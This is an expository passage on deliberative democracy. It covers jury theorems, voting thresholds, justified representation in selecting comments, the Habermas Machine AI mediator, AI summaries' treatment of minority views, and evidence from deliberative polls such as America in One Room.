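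A group's answer can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions with one right and one wrong answer, such as whether a parking charge would cut traffic by a tenth. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. The majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

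Suppose three judges are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 99 judges, the number of members in the Irish assembly, the majority is right with probability about 0.98. If each of the 99 were right with probability 0.4 instead, the majority would be right with probability about 0.02.

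Independence is the weakest assumption. A secret ballot prevents one vote from influencing another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes also become correlated when people see the same evidence. Suppose everyone in an assembly relies on the same briefing, which is sound with probability 0.8 and misleading with probability 0.2. Each member is right with probability 0.7 if the briefing is sound and 0.2 if it is misleading, or 0.6 overall.

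| Voters | Independent errors | Shared briefing | Everyone makes the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.8% | 60% |
| 99 | 98% | 80% | 60% |

With these numbers, the briefing happens to make no difference to the accuracy of a group of three, but it limits the accuracy of a group of 99 to about 80 per cent, the chance that the briefing is sound. An assembly of 99 would gain far more from a second, independent source of evidence than from thousands more members reading the same briefing.

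When members deliberate, they share what they know, which gives each of them more evidence but also makes their errors more alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, diverse groups have the most to gain from deliberation because their members have more to tell one another. If organisers collected private judgements before discussion, they could compare these independent views with the final vote.

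The jury theorem offers another way to compare voting on premises with voting on conclusions. Suppose three judges are each right about each premise with probability 0.6, and all their errors are independent. If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 42 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, voting on the conclusion does better, by 85 to 77 per cent. So a group has a reason to vote on the conclusion if it especially wants to avoid accepting a bad proposal, and on the premises if it is more worried about rejecting a good one.

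None of this applies unless the question has a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. Whether a charge will reduce traffic is a question of this kind, but how much weight to give drivers' convenience may not be. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgements can be correct at all. Assembly recommendations usually involve both kinds of question, so a large majority is better evidence for some parts of a report than for others.

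### How much agreement to require

A group must also decide how many votes are enough. Simple majority treats both sides equally and gives a decision unless the votes are tied, but the result can depend on one person's vote. A supermajority rule, such as two thirds, makes errors rarer but often produces no decision. If the three judges had to be unanimous, they would be right 21.6 per cent of the time, wrong 6.4 per cent and undecided 72 per cent. When they did decide, they would be right 77 per cent of the time. With 99 independent judges and a two-thirds rule, the correct side would reach the threshold only about one time in ten.

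A high enough threshold also prevents cycles. With three options, majorities larger than two thirds cannot form a cycle, because each voter must disagree with at least one link. With five options, as on the Irish cannabis ballot, the threshold would have to be above 80 per cent.

When no option reaches a supermajority, the existing policy usually stays in place, which favours people who are content with it. A two-thirds rule would have required 58 of the 86 valid papers on cannabis. Neither leading option came close, so the assembly could not have recommended any change, even though the present law came first on only 10 papers. Supermajorities are easier to justify when a mistaken change would be hard to reverse and keeping the present policy does comparatively little harm.

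Consensus protects minorities by giving every member a veto, but it can exaggerate agreement. When a chair asks whether anyone objects, silence may mean support, exhaustion or reluctance to annoy other members. A secret vote after the discussion would help distinguish them. Miller suggests a deliberating group may be able to vary its decision rule depending on the issue. If it does, it should choose the rule before members know which one would favour their side.

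A minority report lets the losing side publish its reasons alongside the result, whatever rule produced it. The 38 people whose ballots went to legalisation in the final cannabis count could have used one to explain what they thought the health-led response would fail to fix. If every small faction could write one, a government could easily pick whichever suited it, so an assembly might require a tenth of its members to sign each report. The winning side may also need to give more than one set of reasons. In the court example, judges 1 and 2 both reject liability, but one thinks the contract was never broken and the other thinks there was no valid contract to break.

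## When does a short list, report or consensus statement represent the whole group?

A counting rule such as the Schulze method picks one winner, but deliberative bodies often need to pick several items. Members of a deliberative poll may propose 60 questions for an expert panel that has time for eight, and a summary of an online consultation may have room for ten comments out of hundreds. If the organisers take the most popular ones, the list can leave out everything that a large part of the group supports.

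### Five places for 100 people

Suppose 100 people say which statements they approve, and the organisers can publish five.

| People | Statements they approve |
|---|---|
| 60 | A1, A2, A3, A4 and A5, which say much the same thing |
| 25 | B |
| 15 | C |

Each A statement has 60 approvals, so the five most approved are A1 to A5. The other 40 people approve nothing on that list.

Justified representation rules out this result. With n people and k places, a group of n/k people, here 100 ÷ 5 = 20, is large enough to deserve a place. If the members of a group at least that large all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve something on the list. B has 25 supporters and none of them approves any of A1 to A5, so the list fails. It passes if the organisers replace any one of the A statements with B. C has only 15 supporters, so the requirement does not guarantee them representation,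 although the organisers may still include C.

The organisers do not need to know anyone's age, party or occupation, because they can identify the groups from the approvals. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, count this as an advantage, since the groups that matter differ from one topic to the next. But people count as a group only if they approve the same statement. If 13 of B's supporters had approved one wording and 12 another, neither half would have reached 20.

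### Why researchers wanted stronger versions

Justified representation is a weak requirement. A list made up of A1, B and three statements that nobody approves would satisfy it, because all 60 people in the largest group approve A1. That group would approve only one of the five statements on the list, despite being 60 per cent of the participants.

*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) includes a standard called extended justified representation, which gives larger groups more representation. For example, if a group is large enough for three places on the list and its members agree on at least three statements, at least one member must approve three or more of the statements on the list. The 60 people meet both conditions, so the list must contain at least three of the A statements.

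Balanced justified representation, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in *Generative Social Choice* (2024), requires that the organisers be able to divide the participants evenly among the chosen statements, 20 to each, without assigning 20 or more people who approve the same statement to statements they reject. The list with three unpopular statements fails because A1 can take only 20 of its 60 supporters, and the other 40, who all approve A2, must go to statements they reject. A list of A1, A2, A3, B and C passes. The 60 go to A1, A2 and A3, 20 of B's 25 supporters go to B, and the other five join C's 15 supporters. Those five are assigned to a statement they did not approve, but they are fewer than the 20 needed to fail the list.

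Both stronger versions can include redundant statements. A1, A2 and A3 are much the same, so a reader of the summary learns little from the second and third. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) therefore adds a diversity condition to the balanced version. The resulting rule, DiverseBJR, favours replacing a redundant statement with a more distinctive one whenever the list would still be balanced. Two statements count as similar if nearly the same people approve them.

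### When nobody has read all the comments

Pol.is has to select comments from very incomplete votes. Its main list shows the comments with the most support among the participants who saw them. As Halpern and colleagues point out, if 51 per cent of people agree with one set of comments and 49 per cent with another, only the first set appears on this list. To counter this, Pol.is also groups people who vote alike and shows comments that distinguish each group. This often gives useful results but does not guarantee justified representation.

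In a Taiwanese consultation on ridesharing, participants submitted 197 comments to Pol.is and voted on an average of about 11 each. Votes this sparse may not show which comments share the same supporters. Suppose half the participants approve only comment 1 and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. A list of two must include comment 1, or half the participants will approve nothing on it. But if nobody has voted on more than one of the three, the organisers can tell only that each has 50 per cent support. If they choose two at random, they will leave out comment 1 a third of the time.

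Halpern and colleagues prove that methods that decide in advance what each participant will see can need an impractical number of votes. Their method uses the votes so far to decide which comments to show next. On real data from Pol.is and Reddit, it found lists that at least approximately satisfied justified representation, although each person had voted on only a small fraction of the comments. The drawback of choosing comments this way is that early voters influence what later ones get to vote on.

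### What representation costs

Organisers usually want more from a list than representation. They may also want comments that are civil, popular or acceptable to both left and right, and having to represent every large group could force them to accept comments that are less so.

Revel and colleagues measure how much a list's total score falls when the list must satisfy justified representation. They divide the best score any list could have by the best score possible under that requirement, so a ratio of 1 means that the requirement doesn't lower the score. If organisers score each comment by its approval rate in the political group that likes it least, a representative list of ten comments may, in the worst case, get only a tenth of the best possible score. If the score depends only on wording, such as how civil a comment is, the ratio has no upper limit.

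Requiring representation lowers the total score much less when people fall into a few camps and each camp has a comment that all its members approve. One comment per camp then satisfies the requirement, and the organisers can fill the other places however they like. With two camps and eight places, they can still choose the six highest-scoring comments, so the best total score without the requirement is at most 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33, times the best total with it.

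Revel and colleagues also chose lists of eight comments for each of ten questions about campus protest. The comments came from two sessions on Remesh, a commercial platform similar to Pol.is, with about 300 participants in each session. A person counted as left out if they approved none of the eight.

| Comments scored by | Left out without the requirement | Left out with it | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
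| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Software that rates the wording for respect, reasoning and similar qualities | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

A ratio of 1.05 means a loss of about 5 per cent of the score, which seems small given that most of the people who had been left out are now represented. The 1.18 in the last row is misleading, because the lists with the best wording scores already satisfied justified representation on all ten questions, so requiring representation need not have lowered the score at all. The loss came from a shortcut that Revel and colleagues used to build representative lists, since finding the best such list is too slow for large platforms.

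Participants in this test voted on only a few comments each, and Remesh's software predicted the rest of their votes. Revel and colleagues suspect that the software may have predicted more approval for longer comments, which also tend to get higher scores for wording.

Hafid and colleagues compared a wider set of methods on Remesh data. On the controversial questions, picking the most approved comments left about as many people unrepresented, or more, as picking comments at random. Methods based on justified representation did best for very short lists, and DiverseBJR usually left out the fewest people when the list had two or three places. A method that looked for comments acceptable across political groups was a good compromise, but it requires data on participants' politics. No method was best on every measure. Only two of the six questions counted as controversial, though they found similar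 results in data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK.

### Statements that nobody has written yet

All these methods select from what participants submitted. If everyone writes a long and slightly different comment, there may be no comment with broad support, even though many people agree on the substance.

In generative social choice, a language model writes statements that parts of the group would support and predicts how strongly each person would support any given statement. To produce a list of five statements for 100 people, the procedure first looks for the statement that 20 people would support most strongly. It then sets those 20 people aside, writes a statement for 20 of the remaining 80, and continues until everyone is assigned to a statement.

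If the model wrote statements and predicted people's preferences perfectly, the list would satisfy balanced justified representation even against statements nobody had thought of. No sufficiently large group could then point to a possible statement that all its members would have preferred. In practice, the guarantee depends on how well the model writes and predicts, so someone still has to check the finished list against what people actually said.

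### Which questions reach the experts

De, Gelauff and colleagues ran this kind of check on deliberative polls in *Question the Questions* (2025). In these polls, small groups propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator chooses the few the panel will answer. The choice affects what members learn, and so may affect how they vote.

De and colleagues examined 12 panels from three events, on American political reform, AI chatbots and AI agents. Since nobody had asked participants to rate all the questions, the researchers assumed that people prefer questions closer in meaning to their own. They measured closeness with software that converts sentences into numbers. For each list of chosen questions, they then looked for the largest group with a shared complaint, meaning that every member was closer to the same omitted question than any member was to any question on the list.

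In half of the panels, the moderator's list failed justified representation. One panel at the 2024 event on AI agents had 164 participants and eight questions, so 21 people were enough to deserve a question. Converted from ratios into people, the results for that panel were:

| Method | Largest group with a shared complaint |
|---|---|
| Moderator's choice | 26 |
| Random choice, average of 100 lists | 25 |
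| Language model's questions, average of 100 lists | 19 |
| Language model's questions, best of 100 lists | 11 |
| Best possible choice of participants' own questions | 5 |

De and colleagues' claim that the language model consistently did better than the moderators is true only of the best of its 100 lists. Its average list was worse than the moderator's in two of the 12 panels and failed justified representation in three. The best selection of participants' own questions always satisfied justified representation, and in nine panels it was at least as good as the model's best list. Participants can also recognise their own words in it. But finding the best selection can take too long during a live event, so generating and checking several lists may be more practical.

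The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderators, because the computer optimised the same measure that De and colleagues used to judge the results. They repeated the check with other text-comparison software, and the optimised lists still passed. But closeness in meaning is only a rough guide to what people want answered. One of the optimised lists included "How can we change the system to benefit all Americans in their voting right?" This is close to many people's questions because it is so general, and an expert could spend five minutes answering it without giving much information. A moderator might reasonably prefer a narrower question with a clear answer. The measure also treats each person as caring only about the question they are linked to.

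De and colleagues have added the check to the Stanford platform that runs the automated speaking queue, so moderators can compare lists before the panel begins. The check is probably most useful as a warning. If a list leaves out 26 people with a shared interest, the moderator can look at the omitted question and decide whether there was a good reason to drop it.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

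An AI mediator that writes a single group statement has a harder task, because there are no separate places to divide among the camps. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which a team mostly at Google DeepMind built for small groups. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Participants privately write their opinions, with reasons. They have five minutes and write about 65 words on average.
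2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election, applying the Schulze method to the predicted rankings, to decide which statements to show.
5. Participants rank the statements they see, and the Schulze method picks a winner from these real votes.
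6. Participants privately write critiques of the winner. The system drafts and selects revised statements, using the critiques together with the original opinions and the first winner.
7. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

In caucus mediation, the participants never talk to one another. The mediator meets each side privately and then proposes something all of them might accept. This removes the interruptions and unequal speaking time of a live discussion, but it also prevents participants from questioning one another.

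In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the UK. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The human mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for statements their group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

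In three further sets of groups, 64 to 68 per cent of choices favoured the revised statement over the first one. People might have preferred whatever they had worked on longer, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average over the whole process, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population demographically, but the assembly met for only three hours and heard no experts.

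### How much weight the minority got

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine favoured the majority by using software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". If the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Minority's share of the group | 29% |
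| Minority's weight in the first statement | 0.29 |
| Minority's weight in the revised statement | 0.36 |

The first statements gave minorities exactly their share, and the revised ones gave them more. This is probably because minorities had more to criticise in a statement that leaned towards the majority, and the machine used their critiques to revise it.

This is good evidence that the machine did not just write down the majority view. It is weaker evidence that minorities recognised their own case in the text, because a position on a line does not capture reasons. A vague statement halfway between the two sides scores well for the minority even if it leaves out the minority's best argument. Outside readers who compared the machine's statements with the human mediators' found no significant difference in whether the minority view was included.

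### Follow-up and criticism

In their 2026 paper on Fishkin's trilemma, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. That makes the accuracy of the predicted rankings especially important, because a wrong prediction casts a vote the person would not have cast. These errors may also affect some people more than others. Language models can be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, and they have less information about people who explain their views poorly.

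They suggest showing participants the predicted rankings so they can correct them. This seems well worth doing, since it would catch errors before they affected the result. The drafting stage also needs attention, because the 2024 system ensured only that no two candidates were identical, not that they covered different views.

The 2024 study tested groups of at most five people. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking maximum endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check a summary of 1,000 opinions for invented ones. They propose that the machine work in layers, writing statements for 100 virtual tables of ten people, combining these in clusters of ten, and then combining the ten results. Participants could inspect each layer. But a view held by 20 per cent of people, if spread evenly, would have only two supporters at each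 table. If the table statements omitted it, it would not reach the later stages, even though 200 people held it.

Other critics question the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never proposed steering discussion towards consensus, so a system that optimises for it may conflict with the free exchange he had in mind. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the counting method all reflect choices about what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post in the computing magazine CACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

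The designers had anticipated part of this criticism. They write that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account even if they don't share every view in it. This is a reasonable answer to objections about the text, but it does less to answer the objection about relationships, because participants who never meet cannot learn to trust one another. The 2024 paper also acknowledges this loss.

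A fluent draft may also shape what people go on to say. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that simply presenting an AI's consensus statement could amount to "leading the witness". The Habermas Machine reduces this risk by collecting opinions before anyone sees a draft. But participants write their critiques after reading it, and people tend to comment more readily on what a text contains than on what it leaves out.

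### Minority views in AI summaries

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how well AI summaries represent the opinions of large groups. For their dataset, DeliberationBank, they collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five language models write 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymaking.

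People could not rate every summary against every opinion, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried. A correlation of 0.48 still leaves a lot of disagreement, but some of it is unavoidable because two people with similar opinions may rate the same summary differently. DeliberationJudge's ranking of the five models by how well they represented people had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

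To study minorities more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Across summaries written by 18 models, DeliberationJudge consistently gave lower representation scores to people who answered yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. People's 1-to-5 ratings cover only half of the judge's 0-to-1 scale, so a gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the 1-to-5 scale.

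People who said they held a minority view did not always hold an unusual one. One of them was unsure about the effect of tariffs, as many others were. So the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 lower than others on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Self-description and the software mostly picked out different people, and randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap.

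The result is plausible, but it depends on the judge scoring fairly. If DeliberationJudge gives low scores to hesitant or unusual opinions whatever the summary says, the same gap would appear, and the random groups would not reveal the problem. Asking the minority participants to rate the summaries themselves would be a better test. Even a fair summary might show some gap. If a tenth of the group holds a view and that view gets a tenth of the text, those people will find less of their own opinion in the summary than the majority will.

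Zhu and colleagues found that using a better model made little difference, with average scores ranging only from 0.55 to 0.62. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and newer ones may do better. Giving the models more opinions improved scores up to about 100 opinions, after which the scores levelled off, which matters for anyone hoping to summarise thousands of contributions in one step.

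### One statement or a map

A consensus statement and a Pol.is map fail in different ways.

A council can adopt a consensus statement, but it is easy to get broad support for one by leaving out the points people disagree on. The six members who discussed parking charges could all endorse "Charges should discourage unnecessary trips without punishing people who have no alternative." Ana wanted a charge of £1 and Frank wanted £7, and the council cannot use the statement to choose between them.

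A map would show that most members wanted a low charge and one wanted a high one, so readers could see the disagreement and the size of each camp. Someone else would still have to decide what the camps have in common and what to do. A map based on votes is also not necessarily neutral. The software sets the number of groups, and in the ridesharing consultation each person had voted on only about 5 per cent of the comments. Organisers could add a language model to explain the groups, but *Agora* (2026) cites concerns that this could misrepresent people and concentrate the power to interpret their views.

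The map is probably more useful for an early consultation, when the options are still open, because a false consensus could remove an option before anyone has examined it. When a group has to agree on a text, it needs a statement, and it can publish the final vote and the main unanswered critiques alongside it. The group can use justified representation to choose those critiques. If there is room for five, then for any fifth of the group that shares an objection, at least one of its members should accept at least one of the published critiques.

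## How can we tell whether people changed their minds for good reasons?

A final vote or consensus statement records where a group ended up. To learn whether members' views changed, researchers have to question the same people before and after deliberation. They also need to know what caused any change, since people can change their minds to please a neighbour. Neblo argues in *Change for the Better?* that the case for deliberative reform holds only if opinions change by the mechanisms that deliberative theory describes.

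### Counting the people who moved

Suppose 100 assembly members say whether they support a parking charge, then deliberate and answer again.

| | For, afterwards | Against, afterwards | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, before | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Against, before | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total afterwards | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If 15 people switch from supporting a policy to opposing it and 15 switch the other way, the net change is zero, but the gross change is 30 people. Net change matters to a government that wants to know whether deliberation alters the public's advice. Gross change is the better guide to how many people reconsidered. In data from 21 deliberative polls, with opinions scaled from 0 to 1, the average position on an issue moved by 0.09, while individuals moved by an average of 0.20.

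Surveys taken only before and after deliberation can miss changes of mind in between. In a Danish deliberative poll in 2000 on joining the euro, at least 20 per cent of participants changed their minds more than once, according to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*. The totals don't show this. Support rose from 45 per cent beforehand to 56 per cent afterwards, and opposition rose from 37 to 43 per cent, which looks like undecided people choosing a side. Someone who went from yes to no and back again would look unmoved in a comparison of the first and last answers.

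Gross change can also exaggerate the effect of deliberation, because some people answer the same question differently on different days without having thought about it in between. If ten people would have switched in each direction anyway, deliberation accounts for only ten of the 30 changes above.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) looks at reshuffling, or how much members change places relative to one another. If everyone's support for a charge rises by two points, the average moves but the order from most opposed to most supportive stays the same. If the strongest opponent becomes more supportive than half the group, that person has probably reconsidered. The study found that different notions of argument quality were associated with the outcome of deliberation in different ways, which suggests that people selectively took up well-reasoned arguments. This finding bears more directly on people's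 reasons than a shift in the average does, but it is an association, and careless answers can also reshuffle a group.

### What a control group rules out

Events in the news can change opinions between two surveys. The survey itself can also have an effect, because people who have been asked about parking charges may start to notice them. Separating these causes from deliberation requires several randomly assigned groups. In this invented example, 45 per cent of people supported the charge at the start:

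| Group | Support at the end | What the rise from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Final survey only | 46% | |
| Both surveys | 48% | Repeating the survey |
| Both surveys and a briefing | 51% | Information |
| Both surveys, a briefing and discussion | 60% | Discussion |

Support in the last group rose by 15 points, of which one came from events, two from repetition, three from the briefing and nine from discussion. Anyone who had surveyed only that group, before and after, would have attributed all 15 points to deliberation.

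Most deliberative polls have at most one control group. Its members only answer the two questionnaires, so any change in their answers combines the effects of outside events and of answering twice. A few polls have separated the effects of information from those of discussion. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in these polls who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. In a separate online experiment, people who discussed an issue publicly benefited more on several measures than people who deliberated alone.

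A control group can show that taking part in a deliberative poll changed people's opinions, but not that the arguments changed them. Besides discussing the issue, participants question experts, meet strangers and spend days in an atmosphere that rewards open-mindedness, and any of these could affect their views.

### America in One Room

The best-documented recent example took place in Dallas in September 2019, shortly before the American presidential primaries. A research organisation, NORC, recruited 526 registered voters from a nationally representative panel, and all but three completed the event. Another 844 people from the same panel were the control group. Over a long weekend, participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, with moderators and balanced briefings. They also questioned panels of experts who disagreed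 with one another. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats and 15 per cent of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, with most of their fellow partisans on the same side as them. Some of the changes were very large:

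| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every child a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

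The control group's opinions barely changed. Compared with that group, the parties moved significantly closer together, or to the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals. The gap could narrow without the parties meeting in the middle. On refugees, both parties became more opposed to cuts in admissions, but Republicans moved further.

Participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. Some of this would have happened anyway, because someone who answers 10 can only stay there or come down. A control group is therefore essential. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with theirs, the inward movement remained significant on all 26 proposals.

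Feelings about the other party also improved. On a scale where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. In the control group, both ratings changed by less than one point.

Some evidence suggests that arguments contributed to these changes. Democrats who became less supportive of ambitious spending worried about the national debt, and some came to think that a single minimum wage would suit some regions badly. Opinion moved to the left on immigration and to the right on the economy, so participants did not simply drift towards one party. More than 90 per cent strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but, as in Vilnius, participants' impressions are weak evidence of whether moderators did so.

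### Ten months later

Fishkin and a partly different team questioned both groups again in July 2020. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each participant's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
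| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

The net change in the overall score again understates the gross change, because the shift to the right on the economy partly cancels the shifts to the left on other issues. Most of the movement on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had disappeared after ten months. Compared with the control group, there seems to have been no lasting effect on policy views.

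Fishkin and colleagues argue that this need not worry a government that wants advice. They say the exercise is meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh, and that participants then went home to their usual news sources and a bitter election campaign. This is a fair defence of a poll that feeds directly into a decision, as South Korea's did on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors in 2017, but it is less convincing as a defence of people's reasons for changing their minds. Participants may have forgotten good arguments, but they may also have dropped opinions that came more from the mood of the weekend than from the arguments. A follow-up survey that asked people to recall the arguments and say whether they still found them persuasive could help to distinguish these explanations.

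Voting intentions showed a different pattern. In October 2020, a year after the event, 59.5 per cent of participants supported Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent Donald Trump. In the control group, the figures were 44.6 and 40.8 per cent. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants were more likely to follow the campaign and to think their own opinions were worth listening to.

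The size of the difference is misleading because the two groups differed from the start. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher in the control group, and the share of Republicans was 5 points higher. The control group's starting policy score was also 0.33 more conservative, a larger gap than the 0.27 shift in participants' overall score over the weekend. To adjust for such differences, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a model that predicted votes from people's starting characteristics. The model predicted most participants' votes well, but those with scores between 3 and 5 favoured Biden more than it predicted. The event therefore probably affected some votes, but by much less than the raw difference.

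### Does discussion push groups to extremes?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein would have expected a different result in Dallas. According to his "law of group polarization", a group that already leans one way tends to lean further that way after discussion. One cause is the mix of arguments people hear. If seven of ten people favour a low parking charge, most of the arguments they exchange will support it, and everyone hears new reasons for the majority view. The other cause is social comparison. People notice which way the group leans and may move further that way to stay in good standing.

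"Polarisation" here means that a group moves towards the extreme it was already closer to. In America in One Room, it meant the distance between the two parties. A group could become more extreme while its Democrats and Republicans moved closer together, so the Dallas results don't directly refute Sunstein.

A team that included Fishkin ran a more direct test on the 21 deliberative polls mentioned above. They examined 372 small groups and 139 issues, counting each group's discussion of an issue as one case, for a total of 2,601 cases. They looked for polarisation, homogenisation, in which members' opinions become more alike, and domination, in which the group moves towards the starting opinions of its more advantaged members.

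| Pattern | Share of cases | Average size on a 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men, the better educated or the better off | 45% to 48%, depending on the measure | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If discussion had no systematic tendency, each pattern would appear in about half the cases. Homogenisation was somewhat more common than that, but very weak. The negative figure for polarisation means that groups moved slightly towards the middle on average, by a little less than if five members in a group of 20 had each shifted by a tenth of the scale.

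A single discussion can hardly ever show whether people had equal influence, so the result on domination is useful because it covers thousands of cases. Across them, the same kinds of people did not keep prevailing. Men moved slightly further towards women's starting opinions than women moved towards men's, and the better educated and the better off likewise moved further towards the rest than the rest moved towards them. Particular groups may still have had unfair influence, because a group in which Frank gets his way can offset one in which Ana does in the overall result.

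The researchers conclude by elimination that participants were mostly weighing the merits, since social pressure would have produced a clearer pattern. But opinions that changed at random would not have shown much polarisation or domination either. The missing pattern is therefore good evidence against Sunstein's mechanisms in these polls, but only indirect evidence that people had good reasons.

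Several features of deliberative polls could explain why they avoid the tendency Sunstein describes. Balanced briefings, expert panels and random assignment to small groups give members arguments from more than one side. Moderators discourage votes and shows of hands, which makes it harder for members to follow a majority. Members give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire and never have to agree on anything. Fishkin and colleagues add that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to explain their views to others.

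Citizens' assemblies share only some of the features of deliberative polls, so results from the polls may not apply to them. Assembly members usually hear balanced evidence, but they also have to write recommendations together, which rewards agreement. Researchers have rarely varied such features one at a time, so nobody knows which matter most.

### Do people's preferences fit their reasons?

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) use their Deliberative Reason Index to measure whether people's disagreements about what to do match their disagreements about the underlying considerations, including values and factual beliefs.

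Members first sort about 20 to 40 statements on the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". In a case about a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia, one statement was that laying bitumen on the road would benefit the environment. Members also give their preferences among the policy options. For every pair of members, the researchers then compare how far the two agree on the statements with how far they agree on the options.

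In a simplified example, two members, Gita and Hugo, each rank five statements about parking and four possible charges. We can measure their agreement as a correlation, which is 1 if their rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Both care most about traffic fumes and night workers, though in opposite order, and they rank the other three statements identically, so their agreement on considerations is 0.9. But Gita ranks the charges £1, £3, £5, £7, while Hugo ranks them £5, £7, £3, £1, so their agreement on options is −0.8.

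Gita had assumed the charge would apply all night. When she learns during the discussion that it would end at 10 p.m., she changes her ranking to £5, £3, £7, £1. Ana and Frank disagree about nearly everything.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita and Hugo, before | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Gita and Hugo, after | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Frank | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

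Small gaps raise the group's score. Gita and Hugo have a small gap because they now have similar preferences for similar reasons. Ana and Frank also have a small gap, because they want opposite things and their reasons differ just as much. So a group can score well without consensus. The chapter *Deliberative reason index* treats the score as a property of the group, not of any one member.

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums, and it rose in the vast majority of them. How much it rose depended on the conditions. Group building, in which members first establish how they will work together, made the biggest difference, especially on complex issues. Without it, forums had more difficulty with complex issues, and the prospect of directly affecting policy may even have made reasoning worse. This is awkward for organisers, because the OECD counts influence on policy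 as a mark of success. These comparisons are less certain than the general rise, because 19 forums are not many for separating the effects of several conditions.

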